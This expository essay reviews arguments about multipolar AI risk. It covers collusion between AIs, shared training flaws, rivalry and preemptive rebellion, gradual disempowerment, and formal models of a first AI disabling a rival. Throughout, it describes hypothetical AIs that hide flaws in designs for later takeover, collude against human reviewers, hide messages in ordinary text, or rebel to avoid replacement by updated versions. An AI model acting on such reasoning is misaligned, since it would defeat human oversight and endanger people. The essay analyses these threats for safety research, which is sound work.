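Barnett's argument assumes that AIs would not unite against people. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), argues that people can prevent them from uniting. He objects to treating "the AIs" as a single group. In his preferred design, some AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose among the plans, then specialised AIs carry out parts of the chosen plan while others report on the results. No single system has both the power and the information to run the whole operation.

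According to Drexler, collusion is easier when there are few AIs, they have similar histories and goals, and they can communicate freely, interact repeatedly, and see what the others do. He says it is harder when there are many different AIs, each makes a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and information passes only through narrow channels.

Suppose an AI designs a vaccine factory and hides a flaw that would let it take control later. Ten other AIs inspect the design, and each earns a reward for finding faults. If each independently has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The designer can't ask them to keep quiet beforehand or reward them for it afterwards, so the attempt looks unwise even to a completely selfish AI.

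Whether many AIs would check one another depends less on how many there are than on how many must collude for a plot to succeed. If an AI designing a vaccine needs every inspector to stay silent, adding inspectors makes its task harder. But a rebel who needs only twenty allies can find them more easily in a larger group, which is why, as a reader who disagreed with Drexler noted, dictators keep their inner circles small. Drexler's scheme therefore depends on designing institutions in which collusion by only some of the AIs fails.

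Whether AIs check one another also depends on people choosing to build them with the necessary features. Drexler says these features are practical and often desirable for other reasons, since a variety of critics also improves answers. But a company may prefer one general-purpose model with a long memory and wide access, because that is cheaper to buy and easier to use. If the same model both writes and reviews a plan, there is much less diversity than if a different model reviews it.

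Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, took the opposite view in 2022. He argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out, even if they did not like each other. If people could switch them all off, each would get nothing, but by joining forces each might get a twentieth of everything.

This still doesn't explain why the AIs would ally against people in particular, which is the question Carlsmith raised about psychopaths and their neighbour Bob. Yudkowsky answers that the AIs could verify one another's promises and people could not. Suppose people ask one AI, which secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, to design tiny machines. They ask another, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker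 understands the designer well enough to know the commitment is real, it has a reason to approve the design, even if the two never exchange a message. People cannot join such a bargain because they can't read a superintelligence's mind, and it may not be able to predict theirs.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that the process would be so simple. An AGI's values may not take the form of an explicit formula that it could show to others, and an AI might lie about which code it is running. Companies also have strong reasons to inspect their own AIs closely but little reason to let a competitor's AI inspect them, so human overseers might understand an AI better than its potential allies do.

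*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* replies that a conspiracy does not require perfect verification, because rivals have often combined against weaker parties without it. It describes a hypothetical member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, and one of them seriously considers the tribe member's offer. But they understand each other much better than they understand the tribe member and meet far more often, so they have time to discover the scheme and make each other better offers. The argument depends on AIs communicating much faster and more precisely with each other than with people. Keeping AIs apart would weaken it, although a superintelligence might hide messages in ordinary text.

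Probably the best reply came from a reader of that essay, who suggested that AIs that partly share human values would tend to gather around humanity, and that the others might then form an alliance of convenience against them, as the Axis powers did against the Allies. People would then belong to one coalition instead of being the common enemy of all AIs. But this requires a reasonable number of AIs to be at least partly aligned, which raises the question of critical mass again.

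In Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares people and AIs to a few children nominally governing a city of sociopaths. The children may do well while the sociopaths fight among themselves and inform on one another for rewards, but only until the sociopaths realise they can take the treasure chest the rewards come from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the temptation to collude would be greatest if people were using misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Success would permanently end the misaligned AIs' chances of gaining power, so they would search especially hard for ways to collude just before the work was finished.

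Drexler and Yudkowsky agreed on more than these positions suggest when they debated the matter online. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AGIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but he asked how people could use them to stop much stronger AGIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker AGIs could help design and build defences before the stronger ones arrived. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AIs would remain rivals and how much people could build in the meantime. Barnett is optimistic on the first point because he expects AIs' ability to coordinate to grow gradually, so that people would notice the danger and could pull back.

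### The same fault in every AI

Even if the AIs never collude, they could all fail in the same way, leaving no AI to defend people's interests. Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to correct them, so one flawed method could affect every model.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all hundred AIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example are aligned and a 90% chance that all are misaligned. People would then face the same odds as with a single AI. In a milder case, suppose there is a 60% chance that a flaw in the common training method leaves every AI misaligned, and that without the flaw each AI has a 25% chance of being aligned. Each AI still has a 10% chance of being aligned overall (0.4 × 0.25), but the chance that at least one is aligned cannot exceed 40%, however many AIs developers build.

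Barnett expects more variety than this. Different companies train their models separately, and later adjustments for particular customers and tasks make even models with the same origin behave differently. How much protection this variety provides depends on whether the models differ in the traits that cause harm. Two models might have different manners and expertise but the same tendency to deceive. Millidge also mentions that AIs may come to directly exchange parts of what they have learned, somewhat as bacteria exchange genes, which could quickly make a varied population more uniform.

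However, AIs that share a fault are not necessarily allies. Two AIs that each want to rule the world are enemies, but two that want the world full of paperclips, and don't care who makes them, have reason to work together. Barnett thinks that even copies of one model might each want things for themselves. In that case, similar training would leave people without AIs to advocate for them, but the AIs would still be rivals.

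### When the AIs fight each other

Rivalry between AIs could also harm people. In his 2016 post *AI risk model*, Sotala doubts that people could benefit by playing AIs against each other, and asks why they would not be harmed in the conflict instead. He thinks superintelligent agents would be more likely to manipulate people than to be manipulated by them. In the five-AI country, a fight between the AI at the grid and the AI at the telephone carriers could kill many patients even if neither was targeting the hospitals. Hospitals need both electricity and communications, and each AI might cut off the one it controls to deprive the other of it.

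Adding AI projects also creates more opportunities for failure. If each project has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 40%. Losing control of one AI need not lead to catastrophe if the others can contain it, so this higher risk is an argument against having many AIs mainly where one uncontrolled AI could do great damage before anyone stopped it.

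Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat persistent conflict as the main threat to their own conclusion. They admit that if such conflict is likely enough, people might be safer gambling once on a single AI. Barnett has doubts about takeover, but says he would be very worried by a world war with robot armies. He sees such a war as a breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace, and thinks calling it a misalignment problem is misleading.

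The best reply is that war would usually harm the AIs as well. The bargaining argument for peace between an AI and humanity also applies to two AIs, which may be better than people at finding a settlement. But the AIs might settle on terms that harm people, as Yudkowsky predicts. For their rivalry to protect people, the AIs would have to be hostile enough not to combine against humanity and restrained enough not to fight a ruinous war. Companies competing under a common legal system often behave this way, but it is less clear that superintelligences would without an authority strong enough to enforce the law on them.

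### Striking before a rival does

Bargains also tend to fail when one side expects to become weaker, because it may do better by fighting now. Sotala fears early attacks for this reason, since an AI that prepares for longer becomes stronger but also gives its rivals time to move first.

An online essay on the same problem offers a simple model of this, in which *p* is the probability that an AI could defeat humanity and *n* is the number of AIs that would then fight for control with equal chances. The AI's chance of ending up in control is *p* / *n*. Waiting raises that chance as long as *p* grows by a larger percentage each year than *n* does.

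Suppose an AI has one equal rival and a 1% chance, *p*, of defeating humanity, so that its overall chance is 0.5%. If *p* doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, after four years the AI has a 16% chance against humanity and about nine rivals. Its overall chance has risen to 1.6%, so it does better to wait. If instead *p* grows by half each year while the number of AIs triples, its overall chance falls to 0.25% after one year, so its best time to attack is immediately, although it will almost certainly fail.

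Software updates could create the same pressure inside a single company. If an AI learns that its developers are about to replace it with a version that has slightly different goals, it might see that version as a rival with better training data. Sotala adds that an AI acting early might only want enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs later, rather than to take over the world.

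In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs that are misaligned but not yet enormously capable. Each AI suspects that another may be ahead of it. They rebel one after another, knowing that they will probably lose, and some of them use skills such as hacking or biological warfare to do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This disaster belongs to the many-AI route because no AI ends up ruling the world, and it would not have happened without the rivalry that was supposed to provide safety.

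The scenario assumes that the AIs care so much about gaining control that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Carlsmith's account of motives suggests that many might not. An AI that valued carrying on as normal 1% as much as ruling would not give it up for a 0.5% chance to rule, even if it had no scruples and did not mind failing. An AI that expects its developers to delete it tomorrow has much less to lose. This gives developers a reason to make losing the race less terrible for an AI, for example by promising not to destroy old versions.

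Early rebellions might also make catastrophe easier to prevent. If weak AIs attack first, people will see many failed attempts before a strong AI makes a serious one. They could then improve security, slow down development and stop trusting the methods that produced the rebels. Rival AIs might also inform on each other, since an AI could gain people's trust and weaken a competitor by revealing the competitor's plans. If one AI came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help people stop it.

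For this to work, the early failures must be small enough to survive, and people must know how to respond. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* stresses the second condition, because catching an AI cheating does not tell its developers how to build one that won't cheat. Sotala's concern bears on the first condition, since an attack that killed millions could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, leaving society less able to deal with the next AI to escape.

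In the model, AIs whose prospects are getting worse attack early, while those improving fastest wait. The failed attempts would therefore come mostly from the less dangerous AIs, and beating them easily could leave people overconfident about the others. Tighter security after each attempt would still hinder the waiting AIs, as long as people prepared for attackers more capable than the ones they had already beaten.

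### A few AIs or very many

Some of these arguments fit a world of five superintelligences better than a world of five billion. Millidge calls the first an oligopoly, in which a few distinct AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. He calls the second "fully diluted", with so many AIs that the tools for understanding them come from economics and evolutionary biology. He treats the two as ends of a scale.

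Millidge's case for an oligopoly draws on multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets ahead early can use the extra land to support more cities and soldiers, and then win still more land. Against the computer, this usually leads to total victory. But human opponents can see it coming and join forces against the leader, and after many rounds of diplomacy the players often settle into two alliances of nearly equal strength. Millidge expects AIs to do something similar if none gains a decisive advantage at the start, because the leader might be able to beat any one rival but not several at once.

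That makes a single ruler less likely, but it doesn't ensure that any alliance will care about people. Millidge acknowledges that players in these games can only win at each other's expense, while real AIs could agree to divide the universe in proportion to their strength. An oligopoly also meets some of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, because its few members deal with each other repeatedly.

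A conspiracy of all AIs is much harder to organise when there are billions of them, but competition then has more influence on what they are like. Suppose that some AIs put all their resources into copying themselves and others spend a tenth of theirs on helping people. The first group will grow faster and may eventually crowd out the second, even if nearly every AI was aligned to begin with. Millidge also describes a slower process, in which AIs' values drift as they keep learning from one another. Even if the changes are random, most will lead away from what people want, because only a small share of possible values match it.

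This argument holds only if aligned AIs lose something significant by helping people and nobody compensates them. Human societies have criminals and sociopaths who gain by exploiting others, but in most places they do not take over, because everyone else cooperates to restrain them. Millidge thinks a large population of AIs could restrain its rogue members in the same way if enough of the population were aligned and attack were not much easier than defence.

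Millidge points out that many of the safety measures that would stop a misaligned AI from seizing control, such as improving computer security and keeping the gap between competitors narrow, would also stop an aligned AI from disarming its misaligned rivals. These measures make a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not people could trust the leading AI.

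## Arguments that resilience can fail without any AI seeking power

Arguments about collusion and rivalry mostly concern AIs that seek power. The flood in the five-AI country caused damage even though none of the AIs sought power, and several writers argue that something similar could happen to the whole world. Their critics doubt that aligned AIs would let it happen, that people would put up with it, or that the damage would be permanent.

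### Sudden disaster and accumulated damage

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

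The decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ in the source of the disturbance and how it spreads. In the decisive case, the source is one misaligned superintelligence, which could reach almost every part of society quickly because modern economies and infrastructure are so densely connected. The accumulative case involves many ordinary AI systems, each doing limited damage to particular clusters of institutions. For example, trading software might destabilize banks while fabricated videos undermine trust in elections. These problems might only interact later, when a government that the public distrusts has to calm a bank run.

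Finally, the two kinds of catastrophe develop differently. In the decisive scenario, a superintelligence that acquires more computers becomes better at acquiring them, and nothing slows this cycle down. Accumulated damage grows less regularly, because society may partly recover from each disruption. But society's ability to correct itself shrinks, so each new disruption is more likely to worsen existing problems. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each individual emission seems minor.

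This distinction differs slightly from the one between the single-AI and many-AI routes. The accumulative hypothesis mainly describes erosion, but the many-AI route also includes events such as a rebellion by fifty AIs in the same week, which would be as abrupt as any takeover by a single AI.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh treats financial crises as the model for this kind of risk. No single bank causes a crisis by manipulating the world economy. Banks gradually reduce their cash reserves, but as long as they can borrow from one another, a shock to one of them does little harm and regulators see no reason to tighten the rules. Suppose ten banks each hold 10 in reserve and a shock costs one of them 30. Together they hold 100, so the others can lend it what it needs. If every bank cuts its reserves to 5, the total is 50, and the same shock still does no visible damage. If they cut again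 to 2.5, the total is 25, and the banks can't cover the same loss even together, though none had failed before that cut.

### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices handle much of daily life.

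By this point in the scenario, the damage has been building for years. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked machines attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs that wage economic war on each other daily.

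Then, in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Essential services stop, already unstable financial markets collapse, and the losses lead to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to cooperate on repairs, as a healthier society would. AI systems that made small, tolerable errors in normal conditions make serious ones in the turmoil, and health care and communications start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

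The scenario explains how separate problems could obstruct recovery, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated damage. An attack on the grids of three continents might devastate a healthy society too. A better test would be a trigger that a resilient society would clearly survive, such as the flood in the five-AI country. Kasirzadeh also leaves open who launches the attack. No AI would need aims of its own if criminals or a hostile state did, but if AIs launched it to gain power, erosion alone would not explain the catastrophe. She doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and suggests developing the hypothesis with computer simulations.

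### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a decline that begins when technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of a manager's job, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Highly automated companies start trading mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster than people can. Together they supply materials, buildings, machines and utilities, until this "production web" can run without any outside company. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

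At first people benefit. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to take the companies to court, because competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need to understand what is happening. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend too much on the factories to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

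Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries offer looser rules and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure has the same effect as the group's shared destination. If a company refuses to automate, a rival takes its customers, and if a country forbids automation, another country hosts the factories.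 Shutting down or aligning one AI therefore changes which agent takes the next step but may not change the outcome. Critch thinks that reducing competitive pressure and giving individual AIs strong preferences against human extinction are both valuable and arguably necessary.

He applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries each build an AI that watches for attacks, and each threatens to answer any attack with annihilation. One of the systems malfunctions, and because of these threats, an ordinary fault starts a war that kills everyone. The outcome is much the same whether the system retaliates automatically or reports the false attack to officers with orders to retaliate.

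Some of these stories do involve power-seeking. In the fastest version of the production web, automated organisations on the internet begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Along the way, they leak information to strengthen their bargaining position and send armed drones to pressure heads of state. This is plainly power-seeking, unless their creators intended it. The slower versions better support the case for erosion, although even in those the companies end up with well-defended facilities that people would like to switch off.

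### Institutions that no longer need people

The production web leaves much unexplained about why markets and governments would stop working for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them.

People steer institutions openly by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because almost nothing gets done without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AIs do that work better and more cheaply, most people stop earning wages, and companies have less reason to make what those people want.

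States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep them educated and productive. Its police and soldiers may refuse orders, or stand aside during a revolt, if it mistreats the population they come from. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to keep order would face neither constraint. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AIs could spread without human followers.

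Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. The mistake matters because those two countries suggest that a government that doesn't need its people's labour may still keep them fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, suggests that people need not lose their say either. But all of these states still need human officials and soldiers, so full automation may have larger effects than these examples suggest.

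Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live comfortably but have no influence. People might even be richer than before, while a growing share of the economy served purposes that had nothing to do with them. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

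Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits and shared out the money, people would have to rely on its goodwill, because they would depend on it for their income just when it stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. The decline could start early, because firms and individuals have little reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace.

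People may also lose influence while they still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. Suppose a newspaper's AI-assisted writers produce articles twice as fast as their rivals, but the articles express values the writers would not have chosen on their own. If efficiency decides which newspapers survive, articles like these, all with human bylines, will replace the others.

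### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

Christiano replied to Critch that the production web describes AIs that are misaligned in the usual sense. He asked why a company whose AIs served its shareholders would keep maximising production after the shareholders stopped benefiting. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive could foresee the outcome and tell the board. If food and oxygen ran short, it could work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Another participant argued that once each AI served its own user, people could ask those AIs to work out how to cooperate.

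Critch answered that boards might give up control gradually. At first the AI executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip the checks, even though it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all companies to slow down together, but they cannot arrange it. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and expects small shortfalls to add up over many decisions. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought an AI that satisfies its owners day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

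Another participant tied this seemingly verbal dispute to a practical question, how much work it takes to correct the AI's course. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch supposed. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better, and the remedy is better alignment research.

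They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive world. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third.) The group would still be thousands of times richer than when it started. On these figures, AIs that help people would lose ground to competitors much more slowly than Millidge's account of a very large AI population might suggest.

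Critch thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger early on. Part of a society might start to put efficiency above everything else, and rival societies might copy it or invest in it to keep up. Christiano asked why people who care about human welfare and invest for the future could not compete just as well. He also saw no reason to expect the efficient parts of rival societies to cooperate especially well with each other. He pointed out that American manufacturers who freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would lose out to manufacturers who charged for them. They did not settle the question.

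Another critic argued that governments could force companies to slow down, because a few large countries and alliances control most of the world's economic and military power. The critic added that leaders would have a strong personal reason to act if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that extinction was coming. Critch still put the chance that two or more societies would race each other into human extinction at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He did not say how he had arrived at these figures.

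According to one summary, Critch's story would stop being plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination, and Critch agreed. This is encouraging because it gives people two ways to prevent the same disaster. If alignment had a 40% chance of failing and coordination had a 50% chance, and the failures were independent, both would fail only 20% of the time. But the failures would probably be correlated, since a company under heavy competitive pressure is also likely to spend less time on alignment.

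Christiano's argument is more reassuring for owners than for everyone else, because an AI that faithfully serves its shareholders does not necessarily protect a person who owns no shares and whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that civilisation could drift away from human interests even if each AI successfully pursued the goals it was given, and that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is therefore not enough. Alignment might prevent extinction and still leave most people with no influence over their future. Redistribution could give them an income, but they would also need a lasting way to influence their governments.

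One participant argued that catastrophe in a slow takeoff requires people to keep missing opportunities to coordinate and switch systems off, while catastrophe in a fast one requires fewer mistakes. A slower takeoff would therefore make both routes less dangerous, but it would help much more against a single AI, so failures involving many AIs would be the main danger if takeoff was slow enough. As an invented example, a fast takeoff might carry a 30% risk from a single AI and a 20% risk from many, while a slow one might carry risks of 2% and 10%. Slowing down would halve the risk from many AIs, but that risk would then be five times the risk from a single AI.

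### Whether people would resist

Accounts of gradual decline also need to explain why nobody stops it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks both scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although many people in real societies organise, protest and change the law.

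He adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over most human roles could provoke a mass movement long before AI can take them over. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", because it comes from people anticipating advanced AI and can happen whether or not the technology arrives.

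The objection is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh does describe citizens resisting surveillance, but expects governments to respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken opposition. The disagreement is about which side would be stronger. Resistance is likely to work best early, when strikes can still halt production and soldiers can still refuse orders, so people who wait for clear proof of disempowerment may lose the means to oppose it.

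Opposition to automation would not necessarily make the world safer. Jedlička expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI. Such a conflict might force governments to limit automation, but it might also trigger the collapse of a society that had already lost much of its resilience.

### From severe damage to permanent loss

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses of civilisation, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports her claim that harm can spread quickly, but not her claim that the damage could be permanent, because economies recovered. A stronger version of the reply is that earlier collapses usually left neighbouring societies intact, while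 a global collapse might leave nobody outside it to help.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from disruption to extinction needs its own evidence. A global disruption need not destroy civilisation, and many people could survive its collapse. Human populations are widely dispersed, and some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others. Survivors would not have to rebuild today's banks and data centres. They would need only enough knowledge, organisation and production for a viable future. Failure to recover within a century would not prove that recovery was impossible.

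By this standard, the story of the 2040 blackout is incomplete. It gives reasons for a terrible decade, such as distrust, war and failing hospitals, but does not explain why people in less affected areas could never restore power, rebuild trust or train new engineers. A convincing argument for permanence would have to identify something survivors could not replace, or a continuing force that kept destroying what they rebuilt.

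A recoverable collapse could still kill far more than ten million people, making it a catastrophe in Sotala's sense. The accumulative hypothesis could be right about the danger of mass death even if it is wrong about permanent collapse. Anyone comparing the two routes needs to say which outcome they mean, because a superintelligence that had taken over could actively prevent recovery, unlike a flood or a blackout.

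Sienicki and Sienicki also separate permanent losses that follow a disaster from those that do not. In simplified notation, let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *q* the probability that humanity then avoids permanent loss, and *r* the probability of permanent loss without any such catastrophe. The total probability of permanent loss is

*p* × (1 − *q*) + *r*.

If *p* were 20%, *q* 95% and *r* 3%, disasters would contribute one percentage point to the permanent risk and gradual disempowerment three. These figures are invented, but they show how gradual disempowerment could account for most of that risk even if a disaster were much more likely.

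The argument that a catastrophe would be permanent is stronger for disempowerment than for collapse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history needed people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. A regime with automated factories and an automated army might not need people in this way. It could also detect and suppress protests before they became a threat.

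Sienicki and Sienicki count handing over decisions as a permanent loss of control only if people also lose every realistic way of changing the arrangement. A country where AIs run the tax office and the police can still take back control if parliament can dismiss the AIs and trained officials are ready to take over. If those officials retire and no one is left who can run the tax office, parliament may keep its legal power over the AIs long after it has lost any practical way to use it.

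### Time, visible harm and the lack of a culprit

In some ways, erosion should be easier to deal with than a takeover. It takes years, and it can happen without any AI hiding it or looking for ways around the repairs. People can try one remedy and then another if the first fails, which they could not do after a successful takeover. Partial success also helps more. Every hospital that keeps a generator and staff who can work without AI will save some lives in a blackout, but closing most of the holes in a data centre's defences does not help if a superintelligence escapes through another.

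People could also measure resilience before they need it. Vredenburgh notes that central banks now use stress tests to estimate how well banks would withstand a sudden shock, and she would like researchers to develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI. For one night a year, for instance, a country could switch off the AIs that run its grid and see whether engineers can keep the power on.

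Critics of the accumulative hypothesis say that nobody could track so many small effects across so many institutions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build systems that monitor how harms combine and warn of approaching thresholds. Her reply shows why monitoring would be useful, but not that it is possible. She acknowledges that researchers still don't know which early signs would show that a society was close to a threshold.

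Some losses are easier to notice than others. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, but the disappearance of the last engineers who can run a grid by hand might pass unnoticed, as the shrinking bank reserves did. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from repeated everyday use attract less attention than a dramatic catastrophe and can grow without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

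One of the more plausible ways people might be saved is that a serious accident could turn the public against AI, much as accidents at power stations turned many people against nuclear energy. Vredenburgh thinks this is less likely to work for accumulated risk, because a society that still has some resilience absorbs the early failures. By the time a failure is bad enough to cause outrage, the system may already have passed its tipping point. She also doubts that officials could rely on accidents in good conscience, because a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would be sacrificing its victims for everyone else's benefit.

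The lack of a single culprit makes the problem harder to stop. If one company's AI tried to take over, governments would know what to switch off. But when thousands of organisations have each automated a few jobs, none of them has caused the problem alone, and any that stops will lose money without solving it. Each decision may even be good on its own. A hospital that buys an AI to read scans may save lives in its first week, while its contribution to a national loss of skill is tiny and may not matter for twenty years.

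Caution alone does not solve this problem. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that whether the chance is significant depends on how many decisions they consider together. If each of 1,000 uses of AI independently added a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, a regulator who examined them one at a time would probably approve them all, and the combined risk would be about 9.5%. The same problem arises with a dominant AI, because each slightly more capable model may add only a little danger. Erosion makes the problem harder to solve because the decisions are spread across hospitals, banks, armies and ministries instead of a few AI developers.

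Technical limits would also help less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from generally capable AIs to people losing their jobs and then their autonomy. According to the paper, people may welcome such AIs for their benefits, so much of the risk management would probably come later, in how society adopts the AIs and provides for the people they displace. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several approaches but say that nobody yet has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

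Vredenburgh also argues that if AI stopped improving before it reached superintelligence, people would have little to fear from a single dominant AI, but society could still become fragile as it put existing systems to more uses. For example, under a treaty that froze AI's abilities, companies could keep closing their manual control rooms and moving their systems into the same few data centres.

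## Formal models of leads, redundancy and shared failure

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively prefer a world of many AIs, have also modelled how likely one AI is to prevent such a world. In their simplest model, the first AGI tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. An attack permanently disables an undefended AI, and a completed defence blocks every later attack, so the outcome depends on which AI finishes first.

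### Attack, defence and lag time

Let *L* be the lag time between the two AIs, *A* the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Each AI must first complete its takeoff, which in this model is the period from its creation until it pursues its goals freely and can plan an attack or a defence. Suppose this period, *T*, is the same for both AIs.

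If the first AI's takeoff begins at time zero, it can attack at *T* + *A* at the earliest. The second AI's takeoff begins at *L*, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The first AI prevails if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

Since *T* appears on both sides, it cancels, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*.

This result is surprising, because a fast takeoff is usually the main reason to expect one dominant AI. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year and speeds up sharply after nine months. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival began to speed up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a different answer because in their model only the order of events matters, so a finished defence works however much stronger the attacker is. They acknowledge that the shape of takeoff would matter if the stronger side were more likely to win.

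Takeoff speed could also matter indirectly, by changing *A* and *D*. Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The second AI is safe after 18 days, well before the attack is complete. If a faster takeoff produced AIs that worked ten times as fast, but the lag stayed at 15 days, the first AI would win easily, because its attack would take 3 days and the defence would not be ready for 15.3 days.

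Nobody knows the three durations, but it is possible to put a minimum on the first AI's chances just by guessing their order. The first AI always wins if the lag alone is longer than the attack, or if the defence alone is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

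| Order of durations, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The first four rows add up to 92%, so the first AI has at least a 92% chance of winning.

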